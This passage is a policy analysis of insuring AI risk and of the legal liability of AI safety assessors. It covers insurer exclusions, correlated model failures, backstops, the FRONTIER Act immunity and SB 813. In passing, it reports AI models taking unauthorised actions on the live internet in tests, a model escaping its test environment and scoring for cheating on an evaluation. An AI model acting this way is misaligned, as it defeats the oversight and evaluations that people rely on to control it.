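Re-checks are the remedy closest to adoption in AI, since the FRONTIER Act provides for them. But the developer would still choose its first assessor, and judging by the Gujarat study, a reputation for leniency would probably keep some of its value. Congress could fix much of this by changing the bill to have the Under Secretary assign each very large developer an IVO at a set fee. The developer could not then dismiss its IVO, and the IVO's existing legal right of access would prevent the developer from shutting it out.

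## Can insurers price AI risk and reduce it?

An insurer can be an assessor's paying client only if it is willing to insure AI, and in 2026 many American insurers are arranging not to. The closest precedent, cyber insurance, suggests that even willing insurers may do little to make their policyholders safer.

### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied his criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

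| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI | Does AI fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses that occur by chance, at a rate it can estimate | Models fail in unforeseen ways, and tools to validate them are lacking | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One error could disrupt many companies at once | Yes |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Fines and legal damages can be very large | Yes |
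| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to learn from | Little data yet, though claims should become frequent enough | No |
| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much as the client | Insurers struggle to check a client's safeguards | Yes |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that clients can pay | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small companies | No |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy buyers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
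| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | A policy might pay for harmful or biased content | No |
| Legal permissibility | Settled law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | No |

The Geneva Association calls these ratings subjective. CSIS, the think tank that wants insurers to rely on licensed assessors, reports them inconsistently. In its summary, CSIS says AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five more. Elsewhere in the paper, it says AI fails three and is under strain on six, and it lists loss frequency among the failures. Loss frequency does not belong on that list, because the Geneva Association singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry in its own summary.

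CSIS cites four cases to show that AI has no stable average loss, but they involve different risks, which an insurer would not average together. Air Canada owed a passenger C$812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used deepfakes. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer could cover chatbot errors without covering copyright at all.

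Information asymmetry is harder to dismiss. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 businesses in six countries and found that those that had suffered a severe AI failure were more interested in insurance, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Some clients may not know their own risk either. Eling, Jia and Wang write in *Insights* that many respondents admitted they did not understand the dangers of generative AI.

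Underwriters may be too optimistic about their clients. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported mature controls for autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues doubt that underwriters' skill at choosing good clients fully explains the gap. The Geneva Association suggests insurers could require model audits or outside certificates as a condition of cover, but that depends on having good assessors.

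### Exclusions and limits in 2026

Most business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, which means insurers had priced little of it.

Insurers are now securing the right to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made three AI exclusion forms available in January 2026. Rosanes explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that one of them lets an insurer exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover most businesses carry. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to use AI exclusions.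 The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests.

The insurer W.R. Berkley filed some of the broadest wording, which bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a visitor slips on a wet floor at a warehouse company that plans its shifts with AI software, and her lawyer alleges that the software scheduled too few cleaners. Read literally, the exclusion would let the insurer refuse the claim even if the allegation were false.

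An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG obtained the option to apply one but says it has no current plans to do so. But exclusions are becoming more common, and in July ISO confirmed that it was drafting new ones for AI agents.

CSIS also cites a table that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy, and counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count exaggerates insurers' retreat. The Geneva Association adapted the table from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the new forms existed. Many of the 90 combinations were never plausible, such as an employment policy paying for a patent dispute, and a business needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss.

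The law firm Fenwick warns that even this is becoming less certain, because insurers are narrowing their cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies separately, which can leave a loss covered by none of them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers expressly cover some losses, cover others without mentioning them, and exclude the rest.

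Many clients have not noticed that their insurance may not cover AI. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed their existing insurance covered generative AI. CSIS wants state commissioners to make insurers declare, for each kind of policy, whether it covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring this for cyber risk in 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their clients would at least find out before making a claim.

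Specialist AI policies fill only a small part of the gap, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per client. Frontier developers can buy somewhat more. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is a fifth of the copyright settlement that Anthropic is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. If Congress adopted Weil's proposal now and required billions of dollars of cover, developers probably could not buy it.

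### Whether the fears are exaggerated

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover some AI liability and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They would also treat each kind of liability separately, so that problems with one need not prevent insurers from covering another.

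Treating the risks separately addresses the problem with average losses well. The argument from existing policies is weaker, because the new exclusions remove silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses without mentioning them. The comparison with cyber insurance is fair but not very reassuring, since CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Abraham and Sharkey value that market at $16.6 billion in the United States alone, while Trout and colleagues put it at about $16 billion worldwide. These figures are hard to reconcile, but by either estimate, insurers built a large business from a risk they had once excluded.

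Insurers have also priced a new danger well with very little data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues say later experience showed this to be roughly right, whereas the estimate in a government report of the time was one in 20,000. However, AI agents change much faster than reactors, over months rather than decades.

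Nobody has publicly shown how to turn an AI test result into a price. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that an underwriter needs to know how a test score relates to the frequency of losses, and how much those losses will cost. Without this information, many insurers add an AI clause to a technology company's ordinary policy and set the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. A premium set this way gives the company little reason to make its AI safer.

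Crude prices also favour careless companies. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, describes two frontier developers that an insurer places in the same risk class although only one tests its models rigorously. Suppose the careful developer's expected claims are $10 million a year and the careless one's are $50 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each $30 million. The careful developer may drop the insurance if it is voluntary, but under a mandate it has to stay and pay $20 million a year towards its rival's risks. The memo predicts that such errors will be worst when a mandate begins, because insurers will know least then.

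The available figures on AI failures point in two directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025 recorded incidents doubled each year, while use of frontier AI grew 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents per unit of use therefore fell to

(2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

of their starting level, a drop of about 80%. They warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Meanwhile the largest claims have grown, from a disputed refund in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer that looked only at the falling rate would charge too little for the claims that could ruin it.

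### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the best test of whether insurers make clients more careful with a fast-changing technology. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, the academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff judge that insurers largely failed to do this. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance the criminals behind the attacks. Because they did not pool their data systematically, they were slow to learn which precautions worked.

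Proeve gives the example of insurers asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Applicants ticked "yes", but by his account half the time they had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check only after a wave of ransomware in 2020 and 2021 cost them a lot of money.

He also explains why an insurer might prefer not to scan a client's network for weaknesses. If it finds one and does nothing, the client could later sue. Clients also have a reason to withhold information, since they fear the insurer will use it to refuse a claim. This is a serious problem for Weil's plan, which relies on insurers wanting to know as much as possible. Proeve proposes putting an independent body between insurer and client, like a credit-rating agency. The history of credit ratings suggests that the client should not choose that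 body.

The best evidence that insurers can raise security standards comes from what they did after the ransomware wave. They agreed on minimum security controls, including multi-factor authentication, and in 2021 several large insurers set up CyberAcuView to analyse their pooled data. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have made the wave less severe if they had insisted on these controls earlier. But it took insurers more than 20 years and a costly crime wave to raise standards, and the point of assessing frontier AI is to act before large losses occur.

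Cyber insurers also had limited influence because they covered only a small share of losses, which gave them much less reason to prevent breaches than full coverage would have. According to Trout and colleagues, a business with cyber insurance recovers only 28% of its losses from an average breach. Across the economy, insurance pays between 1% and 10% of cyber losses.

### When one model fails a thousand clients

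Insurance works by pooling risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. AI risks are harder to pool because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses for many policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 businesses. Each policy pays $1 million if the client's AI system fails badly, and each client has a 1% chance of such a failure in a year. The insurer expects ten claims, costing $10 million. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely be far from that. Even in the worst year in 200, the standard that solvency rules typically use, it would face about 19 claims.

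Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and a fault in it would hit them all at once. If the chance of that fault is also 1% a year, the expected cost is the same:

0.01 × 1,000 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it pays $1 billion. It has to hold enough capital to survive that year, and its investors want a return on the capital. The table assumes a return of 8%.

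| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in the worst year in 200 | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.7 million | $79 million |
| Break-even premium per policy | About $10,700 | About $89,000 |

Each client costs eight times as much to insure, even though the expected loss is the same. Selling more policies doesn't help, because ten times as many policies on one model would need ten times the capital, compared with about three times for independent policies. Spreading the clients evenly across three models that fail independently would reduce the loss in the worst year in 200 to $333 million, which is still 17 times the figure for clients whose failures are independent.

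Most real faults would fall between these extremes, because clients use a model in different ways. Conventional software has shared faults too, although CSIS argues that they set AI apart from cyber risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* cites an estimate that insured losses could reach $1.5 billion, while Trout and colleagues put total American losses in the tens of billions. Insurers coped partly because their policies covered little of the damage.

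Insurers could protect themselves in the same way with AI by excluding losses that begin with the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. The 1,000 businesses would then have no cover in the year when they all needed it. They also couldn't recover much from the model's developer. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, generally limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months.

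### Government backstops for catastrophes

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. For comparison, they put American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money. Governments have stepped in before when insurers would not cover disasters on this scale.

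Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator of an American nuclear plant buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators then pay into a common pool, whoever caused the accident. The law caps what operators owe beyond the pool and leaves Congress to find the rest of the money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance on the nuclear model.

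CSIS reports a sketch by Trout and colleagues of an AI version, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose the pool is $20 billion, five developers share it equally, and one of them causes a $30 billion disaster:

- The insurer of the developer at fault pays $0.5 billion.
- The five developers pay $4 billion each, or $20 billion in total.
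- The government pays the remaining $9.5 billion.

As in a mutual, the four developers not at fault would have a reason to watch their rivals. But the developer at fault would pay no more than they do, and its share would be only 13% of the damage. Five companies are also a small group to split $20 billion. Each would owe $4 billion, which a young AI company might be unable to pay. If the roughly 100 American reactors split the same amount, each would owe $200 million.

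After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents fell sharply. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so peer inspection accounts for only part of the decline.

A backstop for AI would also need a clear definition of the events that trigger it. A reactor accident happens at a known site, whereas a faulty AI model might cause thousands of separate losses in different industries. Unclear wording can lead to years of litigation. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

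The American terrorism backstop is a simpler model. Insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the 2001 attacks, which cost them more than $40 billion, and building projects stalled. In 2002 Congress agreed that the government would insure the insurers against catastrophic terrorism losses. CSIS prefers the nuclear model because Trout and colleagues warn that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

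That objection applies to any free guarantee. If the government pays for all damage above $20 billion, a developer has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. Bankruptcy at $20 billion would have the same effect on its incentives. The guarantee ensures that victims get paid, but it doesn't improve safety. The government could charge each developer a fee that rises with its risk, but officials would then have to judge that risk themselves, the job Weil wants to leave to insurers.

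CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now and calibrate it once better loss data exist. It says that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This overlooks that developers and insurers have less reason to be careful as soon as they start to count on the guarantee.

### What incident reports would add

Advocates and critics of AI insurance agree that somebody should collect better data on what goes wrong. CSIS proposes a voluntary database at NIST, modelled on one that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year, because NASA removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, as Illinois already does for frontier developers' critical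 safety incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised data collection, since cyber insurers did so little of it themselves.

Insurers can price common losses much more accurately if they pool their claims records. An insurer that has seen four claims of one kind in a year can be 95% confident only that the true yearly average is between about one and ten, so it might charge several times too much or too little. If 25 such insurers combined their records and had 100 claims between them, they could be 95% confident that their combined yearly average was between 81 and 122, and their prices would be wrong by about a fifth at most.

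Insurers also need to know how often people used the systems that failed, because 100 errors in a thousand conversations are far worse than 100 in a billion. Most lists of AI incidents omit this figure, but laboratory tests can supply it. In August, for instance, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Because that rate was measured under test conditions, an insurer could not apply it directly to a bank's customer-service agent.

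Anaesthesia is the most encouraging precedent, and a better example than cyber insurance of insurers learning from claims and rewarding care. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began to pool confidential claims files and look for recurring mistakes. They then recommended safer practices, and doctors who adopted them got discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved over this period, so the project does not account for the whole decline.

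AI incidents will be harder to learn from. When an AI agent fails, it often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong answers, so its owner may not know there is anything to report. Incident data will also go out of date quickly, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Insurers also cannot use incident data to reliably price a disaster that has never happened.

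Reports of ordinary errors, such as a chatbot inventing a medical code, are of little use to criminals, so CSIS and Trout et al. think AI companies will share data more readily than victims of cyberattacks do. But a report explaining how a model escaped its test environment could reveal a security flaw and would need more protection.

### China's guidelines

China's government is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. On 2 March 2026, according to CSIS, four state bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. The guidelines call for specialised policies and a national system of risk reserves, which will start in three regions, including the Beijing area. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China was already testing a policy for companies whose AI-generated content infringes someone's copyright, likeness or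 reputation.

CSIS contrasts this with the United States, where state commissioners are approving exclusions and the federal government has taken no position on whether AI cover should grow. It notes that Chinese technology-insurance premiums reportedly rose by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry. The growth came before the guidelines, and the premiums cover many technologies besides AI, so it is not evidence that the policy works.

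More insurance would not necessarily make Chinese AI safer. If the state wants companies to adopt AI quickly, state-controlled insurers may find it hard to turn away dangerous clients or charge them high premiums. These insurers also face less litigation than American insurers, so careless clients cost them less and they have less reason to pay for thorough assessments.

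## Who bears the loss when an assessment is wrong

Frontier developers can buy little liability insurance, so they may be unable to pay the victims of an AI disaster. The victims would then look for someone else to sue, and the assessor that passed the model would be an obvious target. A law can decide separately whether the assessor owes the victims anything and whether its favourable report protects the developer. The FRONTIER Act would shield the assessor, while Ohio's House Bill 628 would shield the developer.

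### When a court can make an assessor pay

Suppose an assessor tests an AI agent for a software company, misses a flaw and reports that the agent is safe. A hospital reads the report and buys the agent. The agent then gives a patient the wrong dose, and the hospital has to stop using it.

The software company has a contract with the assessor, so it can sue the assessor for negligence. To win, it must show that a competent assessor would have found the flaw, which is hard in a field without agreed methods. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, and a court would struggle to call either scoring method incompetent. The contract may also cap the assessor's liability, for instance at the amount of its fee.

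The hospital has no contract with the assessor and has lost only money, and courts are wary of such claims. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for carelessly approving a borrower's accounts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 1992, but it let people sue over an auditor's negligent false statements if the auditor had meant them to rely on its report.

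Of the outsiders, the patient has the best chance of winning a claim against the assessor, because courts protect people's bodies more readily than their money. In 1995 Britain's House of Lords rejected a claim by cargo owners against a ship-certification society whose surveyor had let a damaged ship sail. Three years later the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

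### Why an assessor may refuse the riskiest systems

Suppose an assessor charges $500,000 to examine a frontier model and makes a profit of $75,000. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. If that happens, there is a 20% chance that a court holds the assessor liable for all of it. The expected liability is

0.001 × 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 million,

or twice the fee. But a small assessor with $2 million of assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $400. A large accounting firm with $1 billion to lose has an expected loss of $200,000 and should refuse the job at this price. Unlimited liability therefore tends to drive away the firms that could compensate victims and leave the judgment-proof ones.

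Small assessors have other reasons to refuse. The $2 million may be everything the owners have. Common lawsuits could also cost them more than rare disasters. If the system is a popular chatbot, there might be a 5% chance each year that an injured user sues the assessor along with the developer. If defending the case costs $2 million, win or lose, the expected cost is $100,000, which is more than the profit.

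Professional indemnity insurance, which covers a professional against claims of negligent work, usually pays legal costs too, but an insurer has to be willing to sell it. Suppose the government requires $100 million of cover, and the insurer fears the chance of a payout is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 5,000. Its break-even premium is then $200,000, so the assessor must raise its fee by at least $125,000 or turn the job down.

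| Assessor and job | Expected cost of liability | Worth taking for $75,000 profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, no insurance, frontier model | $400 | Yes, if the owners can accept the risk of ruin |
| Large firm, no insurance, frontier model | $200,000 | No |
| Small firm, $100 million of compulsory cover, frontier model | $200,000 premium | No |
| Small firm, no insurance, popular chatbot | $100,000 in legal costs | No |

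### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

Congress could keep assessors in the market by removing most of their liability. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, would make an IVO immune from all federal and state claims for loss when a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed materialized. The only condition would be that the IVO held a licence at the time of the assessment. The developer could not recover its losses from the IVO either.

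The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit, so even gross carelessness would not be enough.

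A victim would face further obstacles:

- The victim must prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by clear and convincing evidence.
- An IVO that acted consistently with its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot have committed wilful misconduct.
- Only a federal court can hear the case, and the victim cannot demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request.

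The rule on documents could decide many cases, because the best evidence of deliberate wrongdoing would usually be in the IVO's own files.

Suppose a model helps criminals damage a power grid. Repairs cost $3 billion, but nobody is hurt. The grid's owner could not sue the IVO, even if the owner could prove that the IVO lied in its report. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers. The IVO could lose its licence, and its staff might face prosecution under the general law against lying to federal officials.

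The immunity has odd limits. It applies only above the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so an IVO could apparently be sued for negligence over an accident that injured 40 people but not over one that killed 4,000. The auditors who would check large developers' compliance each year get no immunity. A subcontractor would "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations, but the bill does not clearly give it the same protection, so after a disaster, a small biology laboratory that had run one test might be the only assessor left to sue.

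Victims could still sue the developer, and without some protection there might be no IVOs. But because the immunity shields it from damages, a lenient IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. Congress could protect honest mistakes without also protecting lies that cause only property damage. The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office does not mention the immunity. In California, by contrast, technology trade groups have asked for a framework under which auditors face "reputational and legal consequences" for negligence, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

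### Caps, compulsory cover and full liability

Lawmakers have options between immunity and unlimited liability. Germany, for example, caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence. In 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed with €1.9 billion missing from its accounts, Germany raised that cap from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence.

A cap makes the risk easier to insure and keeps large firms in the market. In the example above, a cap of $20 million would reduce the large firm's expected liability from $200,000 to $4,000. But $4,000 is too little to make the firm work more carefully.

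Compulsory indemnity insurance guarantees victims some money and gives the insurer a reason to examine the assessor's methods. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" cover but does not set an amount.

| Rule | What a small assessor could pay towards a $5 billion disaster | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $2 million, unless it has insurance | Drives away firms with assets |
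| Cap of $20 million | $2 million, or up to $20 million with insurance | Little incentive to prevent rare disasters |
| Compulsory cover of $100 million | About $102 million | Insurers decide who can practise |
| FRONTIER Act immunity | Nothing, unless victims prove wilful misconduct | Damages no longer deter careless work |

Even the largest of these sums is about 2% of the loss, so most compensation for a catastrophe has to come from the developer, its insurers or the government. An assessor's liability is more useful as an incentive than as a source of compensation, and mostly for common harms. The most promising approach is probably compulsory insurance, with liability capped at the amount insured except in cases of gross negligence or deceit. It would work only while insurers were willing to sell the cover.

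### Building inspectors who lost their insurance

In England, a builder could hire a private "approved inspector" instead of the local council to check that a building met the regulations. Approved inspectors had to carry insurance. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in June 2017, insurers became much more worried about combustible cladding and raised premiums, excluded fire-safety claims or left the market. In 2019 some approved inspectors could not renew their cover and had to stop work, and councils took over their unfinished projects. This happened even though the local council's own inspectors, not private ones, had approved the work at Grenfell.

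Australian insurers reacted similarly. In 2014, fire spread up the cladding of the Lacrosse tower in Melbourne. In February 2019 a tribunal awarded the owners more than A$5.7 million and assigned 33% of the responsibility to the building surveyor, the private professional who had approved the design. Insurers began to exclude cladding from surveyors' policies, although state rules required cover without such exclusions. By mid-2019 surveyors could not meet the rules. New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland relaxed them, so surveyors kept working, but their insurance no longer covered cladding.

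A licensing scheme for AI assessors that required insurance could fail in the same way. After one large claim, insurers might exclude frontier models from every assessor's policy at the next renewal, and careful assessors would lose their cover along with careless ones. English councils could take over because they already had their own inspectors. A government that wanted the same fallback for AI would need a public team able to test frontier models.

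### Breast implants and a certifier's duty

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's notified body and had certified its quality system since 1997. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went out of business, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

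Courts disagreed about what the company owed patients. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 in damages. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

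In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018, and an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in 2021. The French judges paid particular attention to PIP's purchases of approved silicone, which were too small for the number of implants it was making.

A duty to act on warning signs depends on what an assessor can see. With ten business days of access to a model, METR could miss a great deal without being negligent. An IVO with unredacted records and permanent access to staff would have far fewer excuses. Assessors who fear lawsuits may therefore prefer narrow access, even though good assessment needs broad access. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices dealt with part of this problem by explicitly requiring notified bodies to make surprise visits at least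 once every five years.

### How rating agencies escaped expert liability

When a company offers securities to the American public, it files a document that may quote experts, such as its accountants. An expert who consents to being quoted can owe investors damages if the quoted statement is false, unless the expert proves that they investigated it properly. For decades an SEC rule exempted the main credit-rating agencies from this liability, until the Dodd-Frank Act removed the exemption in July 2010.

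The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Another SEC rule required many sellers of asset-backed securities, such as bundles of car loans, to disclose the ratings. Sellers needed consent to include a rating and would break the rule if they left it out, so new public sales stopped. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not object if it left the ratings out. They allowed this for six months at first and then indefinitely. The agencies went on selling ratings and avoided the new liability.

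The agencies could resist because the market could not function without them. If very large developers had to use one of a few IVOs, those IVOs would have similar power and could refuse all work until Congress protected them from liability. That risk is the best practical argument for settling an assessor's liability before making assessments compulsory. The agencies' resistance does not show that they were unable to bear the liability, because they never had to bear it.

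### Researchers who test without permission

A researcher who tests a model without a contract has more to fear from the developer than from victims. Researchers find many flaws by trying to get around a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. The developer can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. It might also invoke American laws against hacking and against bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works.

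In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop private lawsuits, and it is unclear whether it covers someone who tests a model for racial bias or dangerous medical advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI. It thought the obstacles came mostly from companies' control of their own services, not from copyright law.

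In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI developers. A developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed rules for disclosing flaws. It would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, with independent reviewers deciding who qualified. The conditions matter because attackers could pose as researchers. A researcher might, for example, have to report a flaw privately before publishing it and leave other users' data alone.

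This kind of safe harbour (a rule that protects parties that meet stated conditions) is much easier to justify than one for developers, because it takes no compensation away from victims. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would not provide it, because that immunity excludes unlicensed researchers and covers only losses from catastrophes.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, said that a defendant was not liable for personal injury or property damage if a designated private body had certified the AI at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a taxi company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious faults and still puts the cars on the road. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the taxi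 company or the developer.

The committee also objected that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make the companies' conduct seem intentional. Consumer groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. They said the developer would keep its protection even if the state had already begun revoking the certifier's designation.

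In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace this defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The presumption protected only the developer, and a victim could overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary. It gave far weaker protection than the defence, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The bill stalled in committee on 23 May 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025).

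Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the bill's sponsor, Fathom, said that a new version would change the type of legal protection on offer, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). But by January 2026, the main provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis (2026) of the bill no longer included the presumption.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, has a much more modest rule. If someone sues over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can treat the audit as a sign of care but still find the company negligent. The rule does not require an IVO to have done the audit. It also does not always favour the company. If the auditor reported the flaw in March and the company ignored it until someone was hurt in June, the victim's lawyer would show the report to the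 jury.

### Connecticut and the SAFETY Act

Connecticut also treats the matter as one of evidence. Under an earlier bill, according to the audit firm BABL AI, a company could use an IVO's verification in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in enforcement cases brought by the state. Legislators replaced that bill with provisions that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls "substantially similar". The pilot takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031.

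Each Connecticut applicant must propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk. If the state approves the applicant, a jury may later hear that a model met a level of safety that its private assessor chose. The other side should be free to argue that this level was too low, so treating verification as evidence is safer than treating it as a defence.

The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 gives companies more protection. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security examines each product and can grant two levels of protection. The first caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. The second adds a presumption that the seller is not liable, which a victim can overcome only by showing that the seller deceived the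 department or committed wilful misconduct when it applied.

Supporters of safe harbours for AI can learn most from the first level, because it provides victims with a known sum in return for the cap. But this level depends on government staff who can judge the product, and courts have barely tested it. After a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of concertgoers in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, argued that the Act protected the company because it had hired a certified security firm. MGM and its insurers settled for $800 million before any court ruled on that argument.

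### Do safe harbours make developers more careful?

The main argument for a safe harbour is that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that the original bill would have rewarded early cooperation and given developers more predictable rules. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year, and a certificate would remove that cost. If certification requires $15 million of safeguards, the developer will install them because they cost less than the lawsuits.

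The safe harbour gives the developer no financial incentive to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose engineers discover a new danger after the developer has met those requirements, and a $1 million repair would prevent $5 million of harm. The developer would make the repair if it had to pay for the harm, but the safe harbour removes that liability, so the repair would save it nothing. The safe harbour also increases the developer's gain from finding a lenient assessor. If one would grant the same certificate for $2 million of safeguards, the developer would save $13 million by choosing that assessor.

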